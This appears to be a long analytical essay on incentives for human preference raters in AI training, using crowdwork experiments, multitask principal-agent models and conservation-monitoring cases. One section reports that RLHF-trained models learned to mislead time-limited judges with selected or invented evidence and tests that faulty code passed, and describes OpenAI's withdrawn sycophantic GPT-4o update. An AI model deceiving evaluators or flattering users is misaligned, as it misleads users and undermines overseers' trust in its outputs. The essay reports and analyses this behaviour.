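Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless cites them among the sources for the common view that higher pay brings both more effort and better contributions. Santy and colleagues themselves doubt that money is enough, partly because it may weaken people's own interest in the work.

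### When money buys care

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that extra money could improve quality on some tasks. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 each to proofread an article into which they had inserted 20 typos. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each, while workers on the conditional bonus cost $0.97 on average.

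Ho and colleagues argue that an unconditional payment made workers more careful because they feared rejection, which on Mechanical Turk means no pay and a worse reputation. To test this, they told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the base payment. When no bonus was offered, those workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers who had no guarantee.

Ho and colleagues then wrote down a version of the principal-agent model, the standard economic model of a buyer who cannot see a worker's effort. The worker chooses the quality $x$ that gives the highest value of

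$$U(x) = p \Pr(\text{base} \mid x) + b \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid x) - c(x)$$

Here $p$ is the base payment, $b$ is the bonus and $c(x)$ is the worker's cost of producing work of quality $x$. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Raising $p$ gives her a reason to take more care if she thinks better work makes the base payment more likely, but not if that payment is guaranteed.

This may explain why Mason and Watts found no gain in quality. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly used easy tasks, or gave instructions that showed workers what was acceptable. Herbst's typists also had little doubt about what counted as a correct sentence. A raise seems most likely to improve care when workers are unsure what the buyer will accept and can make acceptance more likely by working harder.

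Ho and colleagues also compared the effect of a bonus for good work across four tasks. The bonus improved proofreading and spotting differences between pairs of images. In the image task, it also produced better results than the same amount paid unconditionally. It made no significant difference to transcribing handwriting or accented speech. Each extra minute spent proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found, but workers who spent longer on the transcription tasks did no better. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwriting right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75.4% of the speech right, but apparently could not make out the remaining words even with more effort.

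The size of a bonus also matters. A five-cent bonus for proofreading had almost no effect, and Ho and colleagues suggest that a similarly small bonus explains why an earlier experiment by Shaw and colleagues found little improvement.

Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay, in which the buyer plots the time each worker takes against the quality of the work. On the ibuprofen question from earlier, a rater who can look up drug interactions would probably do better with ten minutes than with one, but a rater who cannot follow either answer would gain nothing from the extra time. The results can be misleading because careful people may simply be slower, and making a careless person take longer won't necessarily make her careful.

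Clearer instructions may improve labels more than a bonus does. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) reports an experiment in which 307 people on Prolific judged whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Some received detailed rules about steps, doorsteps and ramps, some received an incomplete version, and some received only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half could also earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 base pay if eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

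| Condition | Correct labels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Accuracy bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |

The bonus added two thirds to base pay and raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The gain was statistically significant only among people given detailed rules, who reached 86.7% accuracy when they could also earn the bonus. The rules alone added almost 11 percentage points, and a developer has to write them only once.

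But the correct answers came from one of the researchers, who labelled the entrances by following the detailed rules. Those rules require ramps to have a handrail. Someone given only the general standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user can manage a ramp without one, and Laux and colleagues would count that as an error. Some of the 11 points therefore reflect agreement with the researchers' definition rather than greater care. That is fine for a developer who already has a definition in mind, but a developer who wants to learn what people prefer could use the same method and remove real disagreement without noticing.

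Researchers can score typing, proofreading and entrance inspections against correct answers, but most preference pairs have no such answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) had Prolific workers judge preference pairs, but it mainly studies how to choose gold questions, the items with known answers that buyers use to check raters. Applying the results on pay levels to preference data still requires guessing how much a rater's judgment improves with effort.

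### Time limits, unpaid hours and sudden closures

Many raters on hourly pay still have a reason to hurry. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises workers at Google's parent company, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents' median wage was $15 an hour. 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A third of all respondents skipped or passed on tasks every week for that reason, presumably the long and difficult ones.

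A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and being paid for only five minutes if the check took ten. A cap like this rewards speed again. If the developer in the earlier example pays $15 an hour but counts no more than three minutes for each pair, a careful rater who needs six minutes earns $7.50 an hour, while a skimmer still earns $15.

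Some of the accounts describe direct damage to the data. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models through the vendor GlobalLogic, said that when raters didn't know something, their instructions were to ask Google's Gemini and move on after five minutes. Google would then have been paying people to pass on its own model's opinion. A former worker on the platform Outlier described two-hour tasks in which red-teamers had to make a model fail and earned nothing if they couldn't. Paying only for success gives red-teamers good reason to reuse an easy trick that has worked before.

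AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not measure label quality, and they recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Experiments still make it plausible that time limits reduce quality. Laux and colleagues' annotators took 27% longer per image when their pay depended on accuracy, and in Ho and colleagues' study, slower proofreaders found more typos. Measuring the effect of a time limit would require randomly assigning raters different limits and having experts check their work.

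Unpaid time lowers the real wage and can leave raters less prepared. In the survey, 53% were not paid for qualification tests, 26% were not paid for training, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. One rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training to avoid paying for it. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) tracked 100 people on Mechanical Turk over 40,903 tasks and found that they spent a third of their time on unpaid activities, such as searching for work.

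Poorly trained raters may work slowly and conscientiously and still give bad labels. Of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents, 20% said that several times a day they received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and another 26% said this happened several times a week. The report's headline figure of 87% also includes respondents who said it happened only about once a month. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, and Laux and colleagues' results also suggest that instructions matter a great deal.

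Google used to encourage raters to pass on specialised answers when they lacked the expertise. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed the policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood instead. A rater with no medical knowledge might understand only the tone and grammar of the two ibuprofen answers. If the dangerous answer is better written, she will prefer it, and paying her more won't help.

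Projects can also end without warning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a marketing writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had been on a Mercor project for two days when the company paused it. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Her tiredness probably hurt her judgment, but nobody measured the effect.

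Vendors can also recruit far more people than they have work for. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, quotes a worker at the platform Mindrift who concluded, after the platform celebrated its ten-thousandth community member, that there was not enough work for everyone. Mindrift replied that the availability of tasks can fluctuate. Raters who expect little future work have less to lose by skimming. Those who badly need the job may instead fear dismissal and try to satisfy whatever the vendor measures. Of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents, 86% said the standards for keeping their jobs were somewhat or very unclear. If speed is the only standard raters can see, fear of dismissal will make them work faster rather than more carefully.

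### Whether higher pay attracts cheats

Higher pay also makes a job more attractive to people who lie about their qualifications or let a chatbot do the work. Suppose a job pays $0.50 per pair. A careful rater who finishes 10 pairs an hour earns $5, while a rater who copies from a chatbot finishes 60 and earns $30. If the developer catches 5% of the copied pairs, it would need to charge a penalty of $8.33 per caught pair for careful work to pay as well. Copied labels are often correct, so checks against known answers may catch far fewer. If the developer caught only 1%, the penalty would have to be about $42, and raising the piece rate would increase it further.

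Some OpenAI contractors have used AI to do their work despite the risk of losing their jobs. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models had been dismissed for this. One contractor said dismissals happened "all the time". OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and the article doesn't give the number dismissed or their pay, so it doesn't show whether better-paid people cheat more. Reviewers treat unusually fast work as one warning sign. That check works best on people paid by the item, because they lose money if they wait before submitting an answer copied from AI.

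Herbst's results count against the idea that more money attracts worse workers. A 10% higher hourly offer attracted additional workers whose output was higher by 1.9% of the average. But every worker had answered the same advertisement before seeing the offer, the largest fixed payment was only $1.75, and no one had to claim a law degree to get it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about who would apply for a job advertised at $400 an hour. A vendor could find out by advertising the same job at two randomly assigned rates and giving all the applicants a supervised test.

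A developer that needs lawyers may have to pay a high rate anyway, because few will work for $15 an hour. It can check licences to keep out impostors, but a licensed lawyer can still paste the question into a chatbot.

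## What happens when pay follows a measured indicator

A rater comparing two answers about ibuprofen has to apply the developer's guidelines on tone and format and find out which answer is true. A supervisor can check her use of the guidelines in seconds, but has to repeat her research to check her facts. If the vendor pays a bonus for following the guidelines, she will spend more time on them and probably less on research.

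Economists described this problem long before anyone paid for chatbot ratings. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the principal-agent model to jobs with several parts. One of their examples is teaching, where critics of pay based on test results feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardised tests don't measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

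### A bonus on half of the job

Let $g$ be the minutes a rater spends on matching the guidelines for each pair, and $f$ the minutes she spends on checking facts. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, her payoff is

$$U = \beta + \alpha g - C(g, f) - \tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha^2 \sigma^2$$

Here $\beta$ is her fixed wage, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus and $C(g, f)$ is the cost of her effort. The last term covers risk. The vendor's measure of $g$ contains random error with variance $\sigma^2$, so a bonus makes her income less predictable, and $r$ is how much she minds that. Fact checking earns her nothing, so $f$ appears only in $C(g, f)$.

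Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. Suppose this rater is happy to spend three minutes on each part and that her cost is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(g-3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(g-3)(f-3)$$

Because of the final term, extra time on one part makes time on the other more tiring. She adds guideline work until the burden of another minute equals the pay for it, and cuts fact checking until its last minute is no burden. Suppose also that a label is worth $g \times f$ to the developer, because each part is useless without the other.

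| Bonus $\alpha$ | Minutes on guidelines | Minutes on facts | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus improves the label slightly, but a large one makes it much worse, even though the rater spends nine minutes instead of six with the largest bonus. A vendor that looks only at guideline scores would miss the decline, because those scores improve in every row.

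If she cares only about her total working time and a minute of either task is equally tiring, even the smallest bonus on the guidelines moves all of her time to them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured part of such a job is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. A homeowner could easily write such a clause, but the builder would then skimp on details that nobody measures.

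Doing one part of a job can also make another part easier. If the guidelines require a source for every medical claim, a rater who follows them has already done much of the fact checking, so a bonus for following the guidelines improves both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A vendor could pay one person by results for format and tone, and pay someone else a fixed wage to check facts. The fixed wage works only if that person cares somewhat about getting the facts right, because her pay doesn't depend on whether she looks them up.

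### Clearings that the satellite does not count

Brazil's official monitoring system, PRODES, measures forest loss in the Amazon by satellite. In 2008 the government began using it to catch people who had cleared forest illegally. Owners risked fines, embargoes on their property or prison, and counties with high losses faced restrictions on credit. This was law enforcement rather than PES, since nobody earned money by keeping trees, but it is relevant because owners now had a lot to lose if one indicator showed a clearing. PRODES does not count clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares, and it leaves out dry forest and forest that has regrown after an earlier clearing.

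*Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared PRODES with Global Forest Change, an independent satellite dataset. From 2002 to 2008, the two gave similar averages, about 19,000 and 20,000 square kilometres of forest loss a year. From 2009 to 2013, PRODES showed about 5,000 a year and Global Forest Change about 10,000. Satellite counts of fires also rose sharply in 2010 and 2012, when Global Forest Change showed jumps in clearing.

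Richards and colleagues estimate that PRODES missed nearly 9,000 square kilometres of clearing from 2008 to 2012 because of its new role in enforcement. PRODES also leaves out plots below its size limit, which account for 5,000 to 6,000 square kilometres of loss a year in the independent data.

The landowners' intentions are a guess based on where they cleared, because nobody asked them why they chose those places. The gap between the datasets was widest in northern Mato Grosso and northeastern Pará. Both states required large landowners to register their property boundaries, and many hired mapping experts who would have known how PRODES classified each piece of land. But these regions also had booming farm economies, so some owners may have cleared scrub and regrowth just because the land was profitable.

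The enforcement protected the forest that PRODES monitored. Leah VanWey, one of the researchers, called it "incredibly effective in protecting primary forest" in Brown University's *Significant deforestation in Brazilian Amazon goes undetected, study finds* (2016). But the official figures overstated the success. Calculations based on PRODES put carbon emissions from clearing between 2009 and 2013 at about 250 million tonnes, while the independent data gave more than 500 million.

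Richards and colleagues expect PRODES to become less accurate as enforcement becomes stricter, and recommend using separate systems for measuring forest loss and for punishing it. A data vendor could do the same by having experts check a sample of labels that never affects anyone's pay. Raters would have no reason to game that sample, so the vendor could use it to check whether the scores that do affect pay still reflect label quality.

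### Trees planted and left to die

A buyer can also pay for an early step and not get the result. J-PAL's *The Timing and Effectiveness of Subsidies for Agricultural Technology Adoption in Zambia* describes a trial in which researchers offered 1,314 cotton farmers 50 seedlings each of a tree that fertilises the soil but takes seven to ten years to mature. The researchers varied the subsidy at random. Among farmers charged the full price of $2.60, 71% took the seedlings, compared with 97% of those offered them free.

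Only 25% of the farmers who took seedlings had at least 35 alive a year later, and larger subsidies were not associated with better survival. Counting the seedlings handed out would have made the programme look successful at any subsidy level, especially the highest.

Many farmers had spent their own money on trees they later abandoned, so they weren't necessarily exploiting the programme. In *Technology adoption under uncertainty*, Oliva, Jack and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to events after farmers received the seedlings, such as illness in the family, pests or a change in crop prices. A farmer who could drop the trees without penalty had good reason to take them and see how the season went. The researchers estimate that 68% of farmers grew a different number of trees than they would have if they had had to commit in advance.

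The researchers in the trial also offered farmers money for tree survival, so Innovations for Poverty Action oversimplifies when it summarises the trial as a case of incentives that rewarded planting instead of survival. Each farmer drew a reward at random, from nothing to about $30, payable if 35 trees were alive after a year. Among those who drew at least $15, 32% reached the target. Paying for survival therefore helped, but about two thirds of this group still did not earn a reward worth at least six days' wages.

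Paying farmers for surviving trees also gave them a reason to cheat by moving in trees from elsewhere. Oliva and colleagues found that around 100 farmers had more trees at the final inspection than in an earlier survey, which could mean transplanting or late planting. The increases were not larger for farmers with larger rewards, so there is little sign of fraud.

### Baselines that sellers help to choose

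Forest carbon projects earn money from an outcome that nobody can observe. Under REDD+, a United Nations-backed scheme for reducing deforestation, a project sells credits for the forest it has saved, calculated as the baseline (the predicted loss without the project) minus the actual loss. Suppose a forest loses 100 hectares and would have lost 150 without the project. The project has saved 50 hectares, but with a baseline of 600 it can sell credits for 500. The buyer could not find the error by measuring the forest. The environmental scientist Thales West explains in Eos' *Carbon (Ac)Counting* that developers gain by exaggerating the baseline because they can then claim more credits.

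*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 52 projects with similar land that had no project. Only 19% of the projects met their reported emissions targets, according to iDiv, the German research centre where one of the researchers works. About a third of the 66 sites had significantly less deforestation than their comparison areas, and 17% had more. Evidence of avoided deforestation supported about 13% of the tradable credits. In Colombia, most projects claimed risks more than ten times as high as the researchers' estimates.

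*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six evaluations covering 44 projects. Of these projects, 36 reduced deforestation, though most of the reductions were too small to rule out chance. Together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support (margin of error 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large sellers account for much of the excess, and the ratio falls to about 4 without the nine biggest. Three projects claimed less than they achieved. The six evaluations include Tang and colleagues' estimates, so this study is not fully independent of theirs.

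Under the older rules, projects chose a reference area and used its past deforestation to predict their own. Swinfield and colleagues could map the reference areas of 17 projects. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had already lost more forest. For one project in Peru, the average travel time to the nearest healthcare, a measure of remoteness, was 25.5 hours, compared with 13.8 hours in its reference area. A prediction of the project's deforestation based on that reference area would be too high.

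Projects could also choose among several approved ways of turning past forest loss into a forecast. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, another approved method or other settings could have given a more credible forecast. The researchers can't say precisely how much of the excess came from the reference areas and how much from the forecasts. The pattern also doesn't prove that anyone lied, because a developer who sincerely believes the forest is in danger will find the higher forecast more convincing. The certifiers who approved the baselines also earned more when projects issued more credits.

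The industry disputes such findings. In *Science vs West* (2023), Everland, a company that works with REDD+ projects, criticized an earlier study by West and colleagues. Everland argued that the study had added up one project's baseline wrongly, giving 125,501 hectares instead of about 21,983, and had ignored roads, navigable rivers and population density when choosing comparison areas. It also said that global satellite data are too inaccurate for this purpose. The reply was published before the work of Tang and Swinfield, so it doesn't address either directly.

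Swinfield and colleagues tested the complaint that global satellite data miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect, and so make the threat to a forest look too small. Inside 36 project areas, the global data showed more deforestation than the projects had reported, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. No one could make the same comparison in the projects' reference areas, because few projects report deforestation there. They also cite an analysis which found that unmeasured local conditions would need several times the influence of the strongest measured factor to explain the gap. Carbon Pulse's *Over-crediting in REDD+ not driven by "unobserved" variables* (2026) also reports that researchers think such conditions are unlikely to explain it.

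Verra, which runs the standard that certified the projects, has responded to criticism of its old baselines by pointing to new ones. Independent analysts calculate these from average deforestation across a whole country or region, so a project can no longer pick a convenient reference area. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement but note that the baseline is still a forecast. A government that expects deforestation to fall anyway would gain by joining just before it does.

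### Breaches without penalties

Gaming a measured indicator is more profitable when buyers don't penalise it. In a global sample of payments for ecosystem services (PES) schemes cited by Innovations for Poverty Action, about 63% monitored compliance fully, but only about 26% consistently penalised breaches, and nearly half reportedly never did. If a scheme detects 60% of breaches and penalises a quarter of those, an owner who clears enrolled forest has a 15% chance of losing the payment. On a contract worth $50 a hectare, the expected penalty is $7.50 a hectare, and clearing will often earn more than that.

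The schemes have reasons for being lenient. Many contracts cover land that a village owns together, and officials don't want to punish everyone for what a few families did. Owners may also break the rules because of a fire or another misfortune. Innovations for Poverty Action recommends that buyers follow a fixed sequence of giving a warning, withholding part of the payment, and then ending the contract.

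A data vendor can remove one rater without hurting the people around her, so it has less reason to avoid it. But it can remove the wrong person, and a careful rater who can't tell why others lost their jobs may copy whatever seems safe. If warnings explained the fault, she would at least know what the vendor wants, though they would also help a dishonest rater find the limits of the checks.

### How raters can satisfy the indicator

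Vendors can easily record a rater's speed, the length of her written explanations, her agreement with other people and the scores that answers get on her rubrics. Raters can game each of these in ways that resemble the conservation cases. Nobody knows how often they do, because buyers would need an independent measure of quality to find out.

Raters monitored by their agreement with the majority can cut effort where the monitoring won't detect it, as in the Brazilian case. Suppose a vendor reviews anyone who agrees with the majority on fewer than 80% of pairs. In a batch of 100, 70 pairs are easy, and a rater who skims them agrees with the majority on 95%. The other 30 are hard, and she flips a coin. She agrees on about 66 of the easy pairs and 15 of the hard ones, or 81% overall, so she avoids review. The developer gets random labels on the pairs where its model most needs help. A separate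 threshold for hard pairs would catch her, provided that the majority weren't also guessing on those pairs. A vendor can also use gold questions, but a rater who recognises them can save her effort for those.

A careful rater can fail the same check. If she notices that the confident answer about ibuprofen is dangerous and four hurried colleagues don't, her correct label lowers her score. She may learn to choose the answer she expects others to prefer, and the developer would then lose the disagreement it most needs.

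When pay depends on time spent or explanation length, raters can meet the requirement without evaluating the answers carefully. A rater can wait out a minimum time. If the vendor requires a 100-word explanation, she can choose an answer first and then restate both answers to reach the word count, so the explanation plays no part in her decision. The vendor could learn more by asking for a short explanation of which sentence in the rejected answer is wrong, since a rater can't answer that without finding the error.

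When pay depends on improvement, people can earn more by deliberately starting low. Suppose a vendor pays a bonus based on how much a rater's accuracy rises after her first week. A rater who scores 70% that week because she is careless, and 85% afterward, earns a bonus for gaining 15 points, while a colleague who scores 88% throughout gets no bonus.

Rubric writers can exploit a similar weakness if the vendor judges a rubric by how much higher an expert's answer scores than the model's, as with questions rewarded for defeating models. The writer can look at both answers and add requirements that only the expert's meets, such as naming three brands of painkiller. The model might score four out of ten at first and nine after training on the rubric. The developer would see a large gain, although patients would only be getting a longer list of brands. Carbon buyers are trying to prevent the same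 problem by no longer letting the seller set the baseline. A developer could have someone else write the rubric before anyone has seen the model's answer.

### When the model learns what wins approval

After raters respond to their payment rule, training creates the same problem again with the reward model's scores. A landowner has to know what the satellite misses in order to exploit it, but training can exploit a reward model's errors without anyone having identified them, because it tries many answers and reinforces whichever ones the reward model scores highly, for whatever reason.

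Suppose a reward model trained on hurried raters' choices gives 0.5 points for a correct answer and 1.5 points for an authoritative tone. A wrong answer in an authoritative tone then scores 1.5, while a correct answer without that tone scores 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer the wrong answer.

This does little harm on easy questions, because the model can score 2 by writing an answer that is both correct and authoritative. When a question is too hard for the model to answer correctly, it can raise its score only by making its wrong answer sound more authoritative. Training could therefore make the model's errors harder for people to notice while leaving the number of errors unchanged.

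In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used standard RLHF to train models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

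The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Some of their faulty programs passed every test the human judges thought to write, similar to what happened with small clearings in Brazil. No one had asked for misleading answers. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, and the judges worked under time limits, so the exact percentages are poor evidence about current systems. But many raters also work under time limits, and stronger models produce work that takes longer to check.

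A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun agreeing with users too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and user trials, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the measured results more weight than the testers' impression and released the update.

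These users weren't working for pay, and Wen and colleagues did not vary how they paid their judges, so neither case shows how much a bad payment rule adds to the problem. Even a careful rater on a fair wage can be fooled, but bad payment rules probably make the problem worse, because a rater who has stopped checking facts approves confidently stated errors that she could have caught.

Collecting new labels as the model changes can correct some of this, since raters see the answers that training now favours. It won't help if they keep approving the same convincing mistakes. A developer can check for this by giving experts enough time to review a random sample of answers at each stage of training, without using the experts' verdicts to set the raters' pay or the model's reward. If approval from ordinary raters rises from 60% to 80% while the experts find the same number of errors, something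 other than accuracy caused the increase.

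## Checking raters' work and paying bonuses on the result

A developer can't see how closely a rater read two answers, so to reward care it has to pay for something it can measure. Usually it scores raters on a check and pays a bonus to those who pass. Some careless raters pass and some careful ones fail, and how often this happens depends largely on which pairs of answers the developer uses in the check.

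### A bonus for 16 out of 20

Suppose a vendor hides 20 gold questions with clear answers in a batch of 400 pairs and pays $200 to every rater who gets at least 16 right. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels, which gives 20 here.

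The annotator model of Liu and colleagues predicts who will earn the bonus. With probability η (the Greek letter eta), the rater judges a pair carefully, and otherwise her label is a coin flip. On a clear question she is always right when careful and right half the time when not, so her chance of a right answer is

$$\eta + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1+\eta}{2}$$

| Share of pairs judged carefully (η) | Average score out of 20 | Chance of the bonus |
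|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 80% | 18 | 96% |
| 70% | 17 | 83% |
| 60% | 16 | 63% |
| 50% | 15 | 41% |
| 0% | 10 | 0.6% |

The bonus works well against raters who guess, but a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs can expect almost the same bonus as one who is careful on all of them. Suppose the extra time for careful reading is worth $120 to a rater over the whole batch, or 30 cents a pair. If she is careful throughout, she comes out $80 ahead. If she is careful on 80% of pairs, she saves $24 worth of time and gives up about $9 of expected bonus, so she comes out about $95 ahead. She does best by being careful on about 82% of pairs, where she misses the bonus only about 3% of the time.

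The vendor could require right answers to all 20 questions, but a careful rater who slips on 3% of clear questions would then miss the bonus 46% of the time. It could instead pay in proportion to the score, adding $20 for each right answer above ten and deducting $20 for each one short of ten. Being careful on another 10% of pairs would then earn her $20 more on average and take effort she values at $12, so she would gain the most by being careful on every pair.

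Raters who copy from a chatbot will usually earn the bonus too, because the chatbot gets most clear pairs right. If the vendor has only a small pool of gold questions, raters also start to recognise them. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions, avoided this by using a platform that never showed a worker the same gold question twice. However, a worker who has seen all the gold questions on such a platform can do no more tasks.

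### Close pairs and expert review

Gold questions cover only pairs with a settled answer. On a pair where careful people split 60 to 40, a fully careful rater picks the majority's answer 60% of the time, a half-careful one 55% and a guesser 50%. These scores are so close that a vendor needs many more checks to tell the raters apart. The table gives the approximate number of checks needed to keep the chance of misjudging either kind of rater to 5%.

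| To tell a fully careful rater from | Clear pairs | Pairs that split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A guesser | 5 | 270 |
| A half-careful rater | 11 | 1,060 |

On clear pairs, a rater taking full care has an expected score 25 percentage points higher than one taking half care, but on close pairs the gap is only five points. A gap one fifth the size takes about 25 times as many checks to detect. A careful rater's score on close pairs also varies by chance, which further raises the number of checks needed.

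A vendor can also have an expert inspect a sample of a rater's ordinary work. The expert can notice a misread guideline or a missed factual error, and the rater can't save her effort for the checked pairs because nobody has chosen them yet. But on a close pair, the expert's answer is one more opinion. If careful raters and experts both favor the same response 60 to 40, a careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a rater who guesses agrees 50% of the time, so telling them apart would take about 6,800 checks.

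Real data contain a mixture of clear and close pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated how many pairs an expert would need to inspect on four preference datasets, generously assuming that the expert knew how the whole population would split on each pair. On three of the datasets, the expert had to inspect 100 to 500 pairs per rater to make errors reasonably rare. The fourth had mostly clear pairs and required far fewer inspections. A weekly review of a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week could therefore mean inspecting several hundred of them, and a company that can afford that might as well have the experts do the labelling.

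Expert review also rewards a rater for learning what the expert likes. If she notices that the expert usually prefers the longer answer, she can pick the longer one without reading either and still score well on pairs that are close in quality.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues suggest repeating some pairs and checking whether a rater gives the same label both times. The vendor doesn't need an expert or a right answer for this, and a careful rater with unusual opinions can pass. In their model, the chance that the two labels match is

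$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

δ measures how unsettled a careful rater's own preferences are. When δ is 0.02, as in the paper's main simulation, a fully careful rater makes the same choice 99% of the time when she sees a pair again. About 17 repeated pairs are then enough to distinguish her from a half-careful rater.

People may be much less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged answers to their own ChatGPT questions after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 74% of those where they had first called an answer much better and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. If all ten were fully careful, δ would be 0.64, and the vendor would need roughly 300 repeated pairs instead of 17.

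That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Some of the ten may have been careless, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change of mind in the 68% figure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again later in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a more lenient standard, and the ratings were not all of the kind used to train a reward model. A vendor would do best to measure δ on its own task, using raters it has good reason to trust.

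A rater can easily fake consistency by following a fixed rule. Reversing the order of the answers catches a rater who always picks the one on the left, but not one who always picks the longer answer or asks the same chatbot twice. The annotator model doesn't account for such raters because it treats every careless label as a coin flip. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which other checks had already identified spammers, people who answer without doing the work. Most of the spammers' labels looked like anyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, so a self-consistency check would have passed them.

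### Attention checks and timing

An attention check is either an instruction to pick a particular option or a pair of identical answers that the rater should notice are the same. It catches people who click without reading. But a rater who only skims the answers can still pass by scanning for the instruction, and a chatbot can follow the instruction too.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded how 250 people filled in an online survey about drones. They flagged anyone who copied questions and pasted in long answers, or who admitted using a chatbot. On the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm who had really used a chatbot. All of these participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so requiring a record of accepted work did not prevent suspected chatbot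 use.

Some of their checks still separated suspected chatbot users from other people. When asked for the shape of a red ball, suspected users mostly answered "sphere", while the others mostly answered "round" or "circle". Only 67% of suspected users passed a reading comprehension question that chatbots answer easily, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

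Completion time was a poor indicator of chatbot use. Suspected chatbot users took a median of 607 seconds and the others 372, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an older Mechanical Turk experiment for *QAScore* (2022), raters who passed the quality checks usually took longer than those who failed. A long completion time may therefore have been better evidence of care before raters could use chatbots, since switching back and forth to one also takes time. Logs of copying and pasting won't necessarily catch a rater who uses a chatbot to compare answers, because she can send it a screenshot and then click on its choice.

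A minimum time per question removes the reward for rushing, although a rater can wait it out without reading. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) unlocked each question only after the time an average adult needs to read the text, plus ten seconds. It also paid raters 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and left the bonus unchanged for "I'm unsure". With two possible answers, a rater who is 60% sure gains two cents on average by answering, while one who has no idea gains nothing on average. But the bonus could not fall below zero, so a rater who had not yet earned any bonus could guess with nothing to lose.

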